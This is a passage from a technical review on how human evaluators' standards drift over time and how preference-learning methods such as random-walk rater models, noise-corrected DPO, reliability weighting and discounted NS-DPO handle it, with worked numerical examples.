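log-odds = quality − strictness(evaluator, period) − step(k)

The analyst can now track how each evaluator's strictness changes over time, but has to estimate many more unknowns. Twenty evaluators over ten weeks need 30 strictness and time terms in the second version but 200 in the third. If an evaluator scored only a few outputs in some week, their estimate for that week will be mostly noise. Hoskens and Wilson also estimated a separate strictness for each exam question. It may be worth doing the same for each criterion, since the newcomer in the interview study was 1.40 standard deviations stricter about delays in the conversation but only 0.13 stricter about its structure.

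An evaluator's strictness may also fluctuate from one output to the next without drifting. *Cognitive Diagnostic Models for Rater Effects* (Li, Wang and Xie, 2020) describes an earlier model that represents this fluctuation with a random term, which has an average of zero and a separate spread for each evaluator. An erratic evaluator has a large spread even if their average strictness never changes.

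### Strictness as a random walk

The third version treats an evaluator's strictness on Tuesday as unrelated to their strictness on Monday. Since most evaluators change gradually or not at all, this wastes information. Uto's model links the periods by making strictness a random walk, in which each value equals the previous one plus a random step:

strictness(r, 1) ~ Normal(0, 1)

strictness(r, t) ~ Normal(strictness(r, t − 1), σ(r)) for every later period

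σ(r) ~ Lognormal(μ, 1)

The sign ~ means "comes from this distribution", and the second number in each normal distribution is its standard deviation. Evaluator r has a personal step size, σ(r), which is close to zero if their standard is steady and large if it moves a lot, so it also summarises their drift. Essay quality has a standard deviation of 1, which sets the scale. The model also has separate steps between score levels for each evaluator, so that a habit of avoiding extreme scores is not counted as strictness.

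The last line is the prior, the distribution of step sizes the analyst expects before seeing any labels. With μ at −2, Uto's default, half of evaluators should have a step size below 0.14, and about one in 20 should exceed 0.70. When two or three people scored each simulated essay, a prior that allowed almost no drift (μ = −5) smoothed out real changes, while one that allowed a lot (μ = 0) made steady evaluators appear to drift. The prior has less effect on the estimates as labels accumulate.

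Uto tested the model on simulated scores, for which the true strictness was known. The simulations had 100 to 500 essays, five or ten evaluators, and three or five periods, and four in ten evaluators tended to drift strongly. These are the average errors in the estimated strictness:

| Evaluators per essay | With the random walk | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.165 | 0.244 |
| Three | 0.247 | 0.336 |
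| Two | 0.277 | 0.401 |

The random walk reduced the error by a quarter to a third. These results probably overstate its benefit somewhat, because Uto generated the evaluators' strictness from a random walk.

Modeling drift as a random walk hardly improved the estimates of essay quality. With two evaluators per essay, it reduced the average error from 0.569 to 0.552, whereas adding a third evaluator reduced the error to 0.467. A developer who only wants accurate scores should therefore pay for more evaluators per essay before modeling drift. The model is more useful for identifying which evaluators have drifted.

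Uto also ran a test with real evaluators. Ten people scored 134 student essays over four days, a quarter each day, in a separate random order for each person. Uto asked five others to mark in distorted ways. Three imitated drift, one kept mainly to the middle scores, and one mainly used scores 1, 3 and 5.

| Instruction | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Become stricter each day | −1.19 | −1.06 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
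| Become more lenient each day | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.19 | −0.03 | 0.33 |
| Alternate between lenient and strict | −0.35 | 0.16 | −0.68 | 0.17 | 0.72 |

The estimates match the instructions well. The two people with unusual scoring habits but no instruction to drift had step sizes of 0.09 and 0.12, so the model did not count their habits as drift. Among the ten ordinary evaluators, eight had step sizes between 0.10 and 0.17. The other two had step sizes of 0.26 and 0.37, and the one with 0.37 changed strictness noticeably from day to day.

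The test shows that the model can detect large, deliberate changes when many people score every essay. It is weaker evidence that the model can detect small ones, because nobody knows the true strictness of the ten ordinary evaluators. On a standard measure of fit, where lower is better, the model scored 4,662 with the random walk and 4,687 without it. It scored between 4,662 and 4,668 under four different priors, so these data supported linking the days but barely distinguished between the priors.

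### One update by hand

The random walk combines old and new evidence about an evaluator's strictness. Suppose yesterday's estimate for one evaluator was 0.0, with a variance of 0.04. Overnight drift adds 0.05 to the variance, which corresponds to a step size of about 0.22. Today's labels alone suggest a strictness of 0.6, with a variance of 0.09.

variance before today's labels = 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.09

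weight on today's labels = 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5

new estimate = 0.0 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.0) = 0.3

new variance = 1 / (1/0.09 + 1/0.09) = 0.045

Yesterday's estimate and today's labels are equally uncertain, so the new estimate falls halfway between them. Assuming no drift would lower the weight on today's labels to 0.31 and the estimate to 0.18. If five days of drift had built up while the evaluator was away, the weight would rise to 0.76 and the estimate to 0.46.

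This caution protects against one odd day but delays the response to a real jump. If the labels continue to indicate 0.6, the estimate reaches 0.45 on the second day and 0.53 on the third. Uto's method avoids some of the delay by estimating all periods together, so that Thursday's labels can revise the estimate for Wednesday. This doesn't help a live project that needs the estimate on Wednesday, before Thursday's labels exist.

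### Tracking attention

When an evaluator's task has right answers, the analyst can track accuracy in a similar way. *A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy* (Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider, 2010) uses a particle filter, which keeps many guesses about a changing quantity and reweights them as evidence arrives.

For example, a filter might start with just two equally likely guesses, that an evaluator is right 90% of the time or 60% of the time, which gives an expected accuracy of 75%. A mistake has a 10% chance under the first guess and a 40% chance under the second, so after the evaluator makes one, the guesses' weights become 20% and 80%, and the expected accuracy falls to 66%. Before the next label, the filter moves each guess slightly at random to allow for drift.

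Donmez and colleagues report that their method tracked annotators' accuracy quite well without known correct answers, and they used the estimates to choose which annotators to ask next. Other people's labels can help replace missing correct answers, but only if evaluators make different mistakes.

Jung, Park and Lease (2014), in *Predicting Next Label Quality*, objected that Donmez and colleagues had relied entirely on simulation, and that a pure random walk did not fit real workers. They proposed

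x(t) = c + φ · x(t − 1) + random error

chance of a correct label = 1 / (1 + exp(−x(t)))

A random walk is the special case where c is 0 and φ is 1. If φ lies between −1 and 1, accuracy tends to return to a usual level, which would suit an evaluator who tires and then recovers after a break. For example, with c at 0.2 and φ at 0.9, x settles around 2, an accuracy of about 88%. A negative φ describes someone whose right and wrong answers tend to alternate.

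Jung and colleagues give thin evidence against the random walk. They show one worker getting worse and one getting better, and a random walk can produce both paths. They tested their own model on 63 workers who had judged whether web pages were relevant to a search. For most workers, the model predicted whether the next label would be correct better than the worker's accuracy so far did. But it learned from each worker's record of right and wrong answers, which a developer has only where experts have already labelled the items. In *Modeling Temporal Crowd Work Quality with Limited Supervision*, Jung and Lease therefore compared using a limited supply of expert labels at the start with spreading them out as periodic checks.

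Another approach fixes the shape of the change in advance. *Attention-Aware Answers of the Crowd* (Tu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) assumes that an ordinary worker's attention rises over the first tasks and then falls, and estimates how many tasks suit each worker. Fitting a fixed shape takes fewer labels than estimating a path of any shape. But a curve with only one peak would miss the brief lapse and recovery of the CIFAR-10H worker whose accuracy fell to about 15%.

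Large changes in accuracy may be uncommon. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues) examined nine million annotations by online workers and found that individual workers' accuracy stayed relatively constant over long periods. This favours a prior with small steps, at least for short, repetitive tasks. For preferences, the larger problem is that accuracy models need a right answer. An evaluator who adopts new criteria disagrees more often with the old answers, and the model records this as falling accuracy.

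### Tracking criteria

To follow criteria through comparisons, the analyst can let the weights in the Bradley-Terry model change:

log-odds that A beats B in period t = w(t) · [f(A) − f(B)]

w(t) = w(t − 1) + random step

Most published versions give each item a changing score instead. *A Spectral Approach for the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2023) traces the idea to a 1994 analysis of sports results by Fahrmeir and Tutz. A team can improve from one season to the next, but a stored chatbot answer stays the same, so if its score moves, the evaluators' criteria have probably changed. An advantage of tracking weights is that the results also apply to answers nobody has compared yet.

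Comparisons can be too sparse to estimate each period separately. *Dynamic Ranking with the BTL Model* (2021) notes that the comparisons at any one moment may not link all the items, so the analyst has to assume that nearby moments are similar and borrow their data. Uto's random walk makes the same assumption about strictness.

The pairs must also differ in enough ways. In the running example, answer A has 2 more units of detail than B and 1 less of brevity, so the labels reveal only one combination of the weights:

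log-odds that A wins = 2 × weight on detail − weight on brevity

This fell from 0.85 to about −0.40 after session 6. The earlier explanation was that the weight on detail had halved to 0.4 and the weight on brevity had risen from 0.75 to 1.2. But the weight on detail could have fallen to 0.175 with brevity unchanged, or the weight on brevity could have risen to 2.0 with detail unchanged. All three explanations give −0.40, and more comparisons of the same kind would not show which is right. The developer would need other pairs, such as two equally brief answers that differ in detail.

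### Testing for an abrupt change

A random walk is a poor description of an evaluator who is steady for weeks and then changes overnight, perhaps because of a new guideline. Each evaluator has only one step size, so it must be large enough for the jump, and the estimates for the steady weeks then become noisier. A test for a single change compares two explanations of the same labels:

test statistic = 2 × (log-likelihood with a change − log-likelihood without one)

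The log-likelihood measures how well an explanation predicts the labels. In the running example, the explanation without a change gives A a 58% chance of winning throughout, and the other gives it 70% up to session 6 and 40% afterwards. The test statistic, twice the difference between their log-likelihoods, is about 89. If the analyst had picked the date of the change beforehand, anything above 3.84 would be significant at the 5% level. Trying all nine possible dates makes a false alarm more likely, so a threshold of about 7.7 is safer.

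The test also helps date the change. Placing the change after session 5 gives 60, and placing it after session 7 gives 57. A slow decline would also fit better than no change, so the analyst should test that too. A steady fall in the log-odds over all ten sessions gives 66, well short of 89, which favours a sudden change.

With two evaluators, the analyst can test whether the gap between them stays constant. Zhang and Esposito ran this test on the nine batches that their two main reviewers shared. The newer reviewer was stricter in every batch, by 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations. A constant gap would produce this much variation only about 1.5% of the time, so at least one reviewer's standard probably moved a little.

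### What labels alone cannot separate

The Rasch equation shows why overlap can't reveal a shift that all evaluators share. Suppose every new output is better by some amount d, and every evaluator is stricter by the same amount:

(quality + d) − (strictness + d) = quality − strictness

The predicted scores are identical for every value of d, so collecting more labels of the same kind can't determine d. If the average score of new outputs falls by 0.5 between March and May, the outputs may be 0.5 worse, or the evaluators may be 0.5 stricter. The outputs may also be 1.0 better and the evaluators 1.5 stricter.

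Software will still produce an estimate, but the estimate depends on an assumption. If the analyst sets the evaluators' average strictness to zero in every period, the whole fall is attributed to worse outputs. Uto's model assumes that all the essays come from one distribution of quality, which was reasonable because the essays were shuffled. The same assumption would tend to make evaluators look more lenient if they were rating a chatbot that improves every month.

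Comparisons have a similar limit, because they show only how outputs differ from one another. *Preference-Based Dynamic Ranking Structure Recognition* (2025) therefore makes the scores add up to 1 at each point in time, so if all the models in a ranking improve equally, their scores do not change.

This limit affects the interview study. One reviewer scored every batch, and her scores rose by 0.124 standard deviations a month even when taken alone, so the improvement does not depend on the correction for the newcomer. But Zhang and Esposito assume that the reviewers' standards were stable, and they acknowledge that the result would look the same if both reviewers had grown more lenient together. In support tickets, complaints about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to complaints about technical problems. This is some outside evidence that the interviews improved, but not of how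 much, since users may also have become less inclined to complain.

Anchor items, such as the control idea that Zhang and colleagues repeated, solve the problem because their quality stays fixed. But they need to resemble the new outputs in the features that matter. If all the anchors are long and the evaluators have started to score long answers lower, the drop in the anchors' scores will look like greater strictness, and the correction will wrongly raise the scores of short answers.

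Random order can reveal a shift shared by all evaluators when all the outputs exist before scoring begins. In Uto's test, some evaluators scored a given essay on the first day and others scored it on the fourth, so if everyone had become stricter, the same essays would have received lower scores on later days.

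## First treatment: count drift as fixed noise

A learning algorithm can ignore when each label was made. In this treatment, the evaluator has one true preference, and every label has the same chance, e, of being reversed, regardless of what the answers contain or when the evaluator judges them. Drift, tiredness and careless clicks all count towards e.

Let p be the chance that the evaluator truly prefers A. The recorded label is A if the evaluator prefers A and the label comes out right, or if the evaluator prefers B and the label comes out reversed:

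observed rate for A = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p)

With p at 0.7 and e at 0.1, this gives 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66. Rearranging the formula shows what the flips do:

observed rate − 0.5 = (1 − 2e) × (p − 0.5)

A's lead over an even split shrinks by a fifth, from 20 points to 16.

In this model, an obvious pair is as likely to be reversed as any other, whereas in the earlier model of attention, a distracted evaluator still gets the most obvious pairs right almost every time. If a developer includes pairs in which one answer is plainly wrong, p is close to 1 for those pairs, and the share of wrong choices among them estimates e.

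### When the ranking survives

When the flip rate e is below one half, 1 − 2e is positive, so A's win rate stays on the same side of 50%. The flip rate doesn't have to be constant. If fatigue raises it from 0.1 to 0.3 halfway through a project, A wins 66% of comparisons in the first half, 58% in the second and 62% overall. At a flip rate of one half, the labels carry no information, and above that the ranking reverses.

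This protection covers only answers that evaluators compare directly. Suppose A truly beats B 70% of the time and C beats B 75%, so a Bradley-Terry model should put C above A. If the evaluator judges A against B when fresh (e = 0.1) and C against B when tired (e = 0.3), the observed rates are 66% and 60%, and the model puts A above C.

Shuffling the pairs prevents this mistake, but not one that arises because some content is harder to judge. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) therefore lets the chance of a flip depend on the content and on how the two answers relate. It still assumes that the evaluator has a stable preference, which things such as distractions corrupt.

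### When the errors lean one way

The formula also assumes that preferences for A and preferences for B flip equally often. But an evaluator who skims may miss the detail that makes A better, yet always notice that B is shorter. If 30% of preferences for A are recorded as B, and no preferences for B are recorded as A, A wins only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of comparisons. B then leads even though far fewer than half of the labels have flipped. If 43% of preferences for A were recorded as B, A's rate would fall to 40%, as in the last four sessions of the running example.

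A learner that assumes fixed noise has no reason to treat those sessions differently, so it pools all ten:

(6 × 70 + 4 × 40) / 1,000 = 58%

The learner prefers A at a rate that never matched the evaluator's. More labels in the same mix only make the learner more certain of that wrong rate. The 95% interval runs from about 55% to 61% with 1,000 labels and from 57% to 59% with 10,000.

Collecting more feedback helps only slowly. If the evaluator keeps choosing A 40% of the time, the pooled totals reach a tie after session 18, twelve sessions after the change. Until then, a learner meant to learn the evaluator's current preference would favour the wrong type.

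This shows up in the session totals but not in the pooled rate. A steady evaluator with a true preference of 70% and a flip rate of 30% would also produce a pooled rate of 58%. But flips in both directions could bring A down to 40% in a session only at a flip rate of 75%, as in the earlier sabotage example.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

A developer who knows e can undo the shrinkage:

p = (observed rate − e) / (1 − 2e)

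For the first example, (0.66 − 0.1) / 0.8 gives back 0.7. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, built a correction of this kind into direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Training minimises a loss, which is larger the more the model disagrees with a label. The corrected version is

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss for the recorded label − e × loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2e)

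To see why this works, call the loss for the true label L and the loss for the opposite label M. The recorded label is right with chance 1 − e and reversed with chance e, so the top line averages

(1 − e) × [(1 − e)L − eM] + e × [(1 − e)M − eL] = (1 − 2e)L

The terms in M cancel, and dividing by 1 − 2e leaves L, the loss that clean labels would have given. The correction works on average and does not identify which labels were flipped.

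Chowdhury and colleagues proved a bound under which noisy labels need about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons to match the accuracy of clean labels, where e is the flip rate. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 6.25 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%.

They tested the method on a model that continued film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the true preference. After they flipped 40% of the labels at random, ordinary DPO reached an average score of 0.88 and the corrected version 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. Label smoothing, which trains on a blend of each label and its opposite, reached 0.83. The correction also helped when they trained a separate reward model first, raising the score from 0.78 to 0.94.

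This was close to an ideal case for the method, since the researchers had created exactly the noise it assumes and knew its rate. The gains were smaller on Anthropic's human preference data, where nobody knows the rate. As judged by language models, a small model improved its win rate over its starting point by 24.3% with the correction and 22.2% without it, and a larger model improved by 51.2% with it and 45.8% without it.

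Chowdhury and colleagues chose a flip rate of 0.1 for this data after trying four values and checking which best predicted held-out labels. That search can't reveal drift if the held-out labels contain the same drift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say of reward models in general that a test set from the same affected evaluators hides their bias.

In the running example, the correction moves the estimate further from the evaluator's latest rate of 40%. It assumes that the flips have pulled the observed rate towards 50%, so it moves the estimate away from 50%. The pooled 58% becomes 60% with e at 0.1, and 70% with e at 0.3.

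Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) point out in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* that a single noise rate for a whole data set also does not show which labels are wrong. In their simulations, estimating a separate weight for each comparison gave a lower average error than corrections based on one rate.

### Weighting evaluators by reliability

If several people judge each comparison, the developer can estimate how reliable each of them is instead of assuming one flip rate for everyone. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) do this in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. They first guess whether the true preference in each comparison is A, B or a tie, then estimate how often each evaluator gives each label for each true preference. Next they revise the guesses, giving more influence to evaluators who have been right more often, and repeat the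 two steps until the estimates settle. An evaluator's reliability is their average chance of giving the right label.

The mean reliability was 0.646 on MultiPref, which has 227 evaluators, and 0.617 on HelpSteer2. Random guessing among the three possible labels would score 0.33, so these figures don't translate directly into flip rates. The HelpSteer2 figure is also hard to interpret because that data set does not identify its evaluators. Huang and colleagues treated each label position in the record as an evaluator, which gave six evaluators with reliabilities from 0.479 to 0.699.

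The method drops comparisons that it judges to be ties and gives more weight in training to those on which reliable evaluators agree. These are some of the results for a model with eight billion parameters, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on Arena-Hard, a test that measures how often its answers beat those of an older GPT-4 model:

| Training data and method | Win rate without weighting | Win rate with weighting |
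|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, DPO | 43.7% | 46.6% |
| HelpSteer2, DPO | 35.0% | 36.7% |
| HelpSteer2, SimPO (a variant of DPO) | 6.1% | 26.1% |

Before any of this training, the model won 36.9% of the time. SimPO without the weighting reduced that sharply, and the largest gain from the weighting was a partial recovery of this loss. The weighting also did not help in every case. With a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DPO on MultiPref scored 78.2% without the weighting and 77.1% with it.

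Some of the benefit probably comes from discarding doubtful comparisons. The share of MultiPref comparisons counted as ties rose from 12% under simple voting to 29%. When Huang and colleagues instead removed the comparisons evaluators had said they were least confident about, DPO reached 45.2%, achieving about half of the full method's gain.

Fixed reliability scores work for evaluators who differ in skill or care but stay the same over time. Someone who labels carefully in March and carelessly in May gets one middling score, so the method gives too little weight to the March labels and too much to the May labels. The first evaluator to notice a real flaw will look unreliable for disagreeing with everyone else. If most of the group later adopts that evaluator's standard, those who keep the old one will look unreliable instead.

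Assuming a fixed reliability for the single evaluator in the running example would give all 1,000 labels equal weight and leave the pooled rate at 58%.

### Inconsistent scores in PRISM and PluriHarms

How often people contradict themselves may not give an accurate flip rate. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such contradictions in PRISM, where people score chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, where people score how harmful a prompt is. The researchers found pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

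| Data set | Inconsistent pairs | Share | Median evaluator's own share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 136 of 683 | 19.9% | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 240 of 673 | 35.7% | 36.7% |

The PRISM share depends heavily on which pairs the researchers include. In a robustness check with a wider pool of 43,933 pairs, 54.9% were inconsistent.

Many of these differences can be explained without any change in the evaluator. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers. In the rest, people may have given different scores because one answer was better. The PluriHarms figure comes from just seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of them differed in real harm. In one of those four, the first prompt asked how a school records and shares grades, and the second asked what personal details the school keeps about its pupils. People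 sensibly rated the second as more harmful on average, 51 against 28.

A stricter comparison, limited to pairs with the same prompt, answer and model, leaves 44 inconsistent pairs in PRISM. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. These scores are inconsistent, but the variation could easily be scatter, and the reported differences don't include direction. Finding drift would require putting each person's repeated scores in date order and checking whether they moved the same way across many items.

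Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency is not neutral noise. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the evaluators rated prompts 13.2 points less harmful on average. If careless labels are biased towards "harmless", averaging will not remove the bias. But this result uses a different measure of inconsistency, based on how much a person's scores vary among different prompts on one theme, relative to that person's usual variation. Someone who carefully separates mild prompts from severe ones could also look inconsistent by this measure, so the gap is weak evidence that random errors are biased in one direction.

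### A shift shared by many evaluators

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest why errors might lean the same way across a whole workforce. Evaluators often work for the same few contractors, with similar schedules, workloads and exposure to disturbing material. Sustained strain could lead them to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation over answers that move on to practical help. They could bring the strain from safety labelling, or it could build up while they compare answers to people in distress.

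Such a shift would survive averaging, as in the 3-point example in the first section, even if every evaluator responded independently. Correlation between evaluators adds a separate problem, because it makes a large workforce less informative than it looks. For 1,000 evaluators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the calculation is

1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1) ≈ 48

The labels are then only as precise as labels from about 48 independent people. Reliability weighting would not help against a shared shift, and could even give the affected labels more weight, because evaluators who shift together still agree.

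Training could enlarge a small shift. If the preference for a comforting answer over another answer rises from 50% to 53%, the difference in reward between them rises by about 0.12. In the ideal case that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk analyse, this multiplies the odds that the trained model gives the comforting answer rather than the other by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With λ at 0.1, the odds would more than triple.

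This is a hypothesis, and the numbers are illustrations. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not measured the effect in any evaluator or model. The public evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, and nobody has shown that strain changes comparisons of chatbot answers.

One proposed audit would give models 200 prompts, some about grief, abuse or loneliness and some neutral, and measure how quickly and strongly the answers offer validation. If the hypothesis is right, validation should come fastest and be strongest on the distressing prompts. A planned pilot on three versions of one open model would test whether these measurements work. Even a clear result would not show that strained evaluators were the cause, because developers may deliberately train models to be comforting.

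A more direct test needs records of who made each label, when, and what they had recently read. Companies rarely publish these records. If the hypothesis is right, an evaluator's preference for validating answers should grow as they read more distressing material. The hypothesis becomes less likely if choices stay stable over time after controlling for topics, model versions and guideline changes.

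## Second treatment: track drift in stored feedback

If an evaluator's standard changes, a learner can track it by giving recent labels more weight than old ones. The simplest way is a window, which uses the last n labels and ignores the rest. Discounting keeps every label but reduces its weight by a fixed factor for each session since it was given. Both methods aim to estimate the evaluator's current standard instead of a pooled average.

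### How much to remember

A longer window makes the estimate less noisy but more out of date. To find the best length, suppose an evaluator scores outputs of equal quality and becomes more lenient by d points with each label, while random error has a standard deviation of s. The learner estimates the evaluator's current average score as the mean of the last n labels.

The newest label is up to date, the one before it is d points too low, and the oldest is (n − 1)d points too low. The mean therefore lags by d(n − 1)/2 points. Random error adds a variance of s²/n, so

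expected squared error = s²/n + d²(n − 1)²/4

Setting the derivative to zero gives n²(n − 1) = 2s²/d². Unless the window is very short, the best n is close to the cube root of 2s²/d². If s is 2 and d is 0.01 (one point of extra leniency every 100 labels), the best n is about 43 labels, the cube root of 80,000.

| Labels in the window | Variance from random error | Squared lag | Typical error in points |
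|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.002 | 0.63 |
| 43 | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.245 | 0.53 |
| 200 | 0.020 | 0.990 | 1.00 |

Collecting labels faster helps if the evaluator's standard drifts with time. Doubling the number of labels collected per day would then halve d, lengthen the best window to about 68 labels and cut the typical error by a fifth. If labelling changes the evaluator's standard, for instance through fatigue, d stays the same and the error stays at 0.37 however many labels the developer collects.

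When drift is eight times faster, the best window is a quarter as long. The typical error doubles, because it grows with the cube root of the drift rate. *Operational Regimes in Non-Convex Optimization* (2026) derives the same trade-off for a noisy signal that can move only a limited distance per step, and states that in that setting, no method can make the error grow more slowly.

A developer rarely knows d. In *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, Mazzetto and Upfal (2023) give a rule that doesn't require it. The learner starts with the latest label and repeatedly doubles the window, each time comparing the estimates from the longer and shorter windows. If the estimates differ by more than chance would explain, the standard has probably moved, and the learner uses the shorter window. They proved that the resulting error is almost as low as if the learner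 had known the amount of drift in advance.

ADWIN, another adaptive method, cuts off the older part of a window when it is inconsistent with the newer part. *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) proves that under slow drift, ADWIN's window grows until its length is roughly proportional to d^(−2/3), the same scaling as in the formula.

### Windows and discounts in the running example

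In the running example, a window of the last three sessions gives A 40% of comparisons. To discount by 0.7 per session, the learner gives session 10 a weight of 1, session 9 a weight of 0.7, session 8 a weight of 0.49 and so on. The weights of the last four sessions add up to 2.533 and those of the first six to 0.706:

(2.533 × 40% + 0.706 × 70%) / 3.239 = 46.5%

Both methods favour B, but they take time to get there:

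| After session | All labels | Discount of 0.7 | Window of three sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 7 | 65.7% | 60.2% | 60.0% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 53.8% | 50.0% |
| 9 | 60.0% | 49.5% | 40.0% |
| 10 | 58.0% | 46.5% | 40.0% |

B's lead is also less certain with discounting. The 95% interval for A is about 42% to 51%, compared with 34% to 46% with the window.

A longer memory would reverse the result. With a discount of 0.9 per session, A gets 54%, and with a window of seven sessions, it gets 53%. The developer's choice of memory length therefore determines which type of answer the learner ranks higher.

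With the doubling rule, a learner would make that choice from the data. Starting from one session, it would find that A gets 40% of the last 100, 200 and 400 labels, but 55% of the last 800. The 15-point gap is about nine standard errors, so a learner using an ordinary significance test would stop at 400 labels, which cover exactly the sessions since the change. Mazzetto and Upfal's proof requires a much wider margin for error, and by a rough calculation, their published rule would need thousands of labels on each side of the change to detect it.

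### Discounting in language-model training

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, added a discount to DPO. They call the result non-stationary direct preference optimization, or NS-DPO. Its loss is

total loss = sum over comparisons of γ^(T − t − 1) × DPO loss for that comparison

where T is the present, t is the time step at which the evaluator made the comparison, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The latest comparisons count in full, and with γ at 0.95, one made 50 steps before the present has a weight of about 8%. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

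Son and colleagues also proved a limit on how far the trained model's expected reward can fall short of the best model for the present standard. For a fixed number of features, and leaving out slowly growing terms, the limit is proportional to

√B / n^(1/4)

where n is the number of comparisons and B is the total distance that the true preference weights travel over the whole period. If the weights jump once and then stay put, B is fixed and the limit shrinks as labels accumulate, though halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons. If the weights keep drifting at a steady rate, B grows in step with n. The limit then grows as well, so it guarantees nothing useful.

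The proof covers only simple models in which preferences depend on a weighted sum of features. It also assumes that the developer knows an upper limit on B, because the recommended γ depends on it. A developer who could measure B that well would already have solved much of the problem of estimating drift.

The exact value of γ may matter less than this suggests. In a small simulation, 20 comparisons arrived at each of 100 time steps. The true weights stayed fixed for the first third of the steps, changed gradually during the second, and stayed at their new values for the last. NS-DPO predicted at least 80% of the new preferences correctly with γ anywhere from 0.5 to 0.97. A windowed version of DPO also beat ordinary DPO but was more sensitive to the window length. It worked best with a window of 33 steps, about as long as the final stable period.

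Son and colleagues then trained Llama 2, a language model with seven billion parameters, on three data sets with changing labels:

- For prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of model answers, the labels switched abruptly from one reward model's choices to another's.
- For a set of prompts about harmful requests, the labels moved from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety, either abruptly or gradually.
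- For survey questions on global issues, the labels moved gradually from American opinions to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones.

NS-DPO was up to 20 percentage points more accurate than ordinary DPO when the switch was abrupt, came late and affected most comparisons. Its lead exceeded 10 points when the labels moved gradually from helpfulness to safety. On the survey questions it scored above 60%, against about 55% for DPO. Adding the time step to each prompt made little difference to ordinary DPO's accuracy. When the labels did not change, NS-DPO matched DPO, so a mild discount may do little harm if there is no drift.

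All of this drift was simulated. The survey answers came from real people, but the researchers created the drift by shifting the labels from one country's answers to another's, so nobody in the data changed their mind. In the two data sets labelled by reward models, they assigned comparisons to time steps at random, so the prompts and answers did not change along with the labels, although in a real project they often would. For the helpfulness and safety data, they calculated γ from the date of the change, but a developer would usually have to estimate that date.

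The test labels always came from the new standard, so following the change was correct by design. Son and colleagues say that they treat present preferences as the most important. The experiments therefore show that discounting can recover a recent standard from mixed labels, but not whether that standard is the right one.

### Forgetting one criterion at a time

Discounting an old label gives less weight to everything it recorded, including criteria that have not changed. Suppose the evaluator in the running example had also judged accuracy. A new preference for brevity would be a reason to distrust the old labels about length, but they would still be good evidence of how much the evaluator values accuracy.

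*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) presents a system that forgets more selectively. The system chooses an answer for a user from several language models and receives only the user's score for that answer. In most such systems, uncertainty about a feature falls steadily as scores accumulate. PEARL raises it again when a prediction misses by more than the user's recent average error, but only for the combination of features in that answer. If the answer was both long and accurate, one surprising score can't show which of the two the user now values differently, so the system needs more scores.

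On data from PRISM, which covers 1,500 people and 21 language models, this method scored 3 to 10 points higher than windows and discounting. The researchers simulated the changes in preference here too. The advantage depends on people changing some criteria while keeping others. That seems likely for a reader who comes to prefer shorter answers, but the simulation can't show how often it happens.

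### Comparing each score with its neighbours

A developer can also avoid comparing old scores with new ones. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) used this approach to train agents in video games. Its data came from GUIDE, an earlier system in which 50 people watched an agent learn three games and continuously scored its behaviour from −1 to 1. Each person spent 5 minutes on Bowling and 10 minutes each on Find Treasure and Hide and Seek.

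GUIDE trains a reward model to predict these scores, then uses the model to continue training the agent after the person has left. Pref-GUIDE turns the scores into comparisons first:

1. Take ten consecutive scores, which cover five seconds.
2. Compare every pair among them, which gives 45 comparisons.
3. Record a tie if two scores differ by less than 5% of the full range, and otherwise prefer the behaviour with the higher score.
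4. Train a Bradley-Terry reward model for that evaluator on comparisons from all the windows.

Suppose an evaluator scores two behaviours 0.6 and 0.3 in the first minute, then becomes stricter and scores them 0.1 and −0.2 in the ninth. A model that predicts raw scores gets two different targets for the same behaviour, but the first behaviour scores higher than the second both times. Comparing scores only within a window therefore removes the effect of slow changes in strictness.

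Pref-GUIDE removes one kind of drift but doesn't track changes in the evaluator's criteria. If the evaluator rewards exploring early on and going straight to the target later, the early windows favour exploring and the late ones favour going straight to the target. Pref-GUIDE trains on both sets with equal weight.

Ji and Chen first tested the method on the 15 evaluators with the highest scores on cognitive tests. Agents trained with Pref-GUIDE did better than those trained with GUIDE in all three games. When they used all 50 evaluators, Pref-GUIDE did slightly worse than GUIDE in Find Treasure. Ji and Chen attribute this to noise and bias in the weaker evaluators' feedback, which remain when scores are turned into comparisons.

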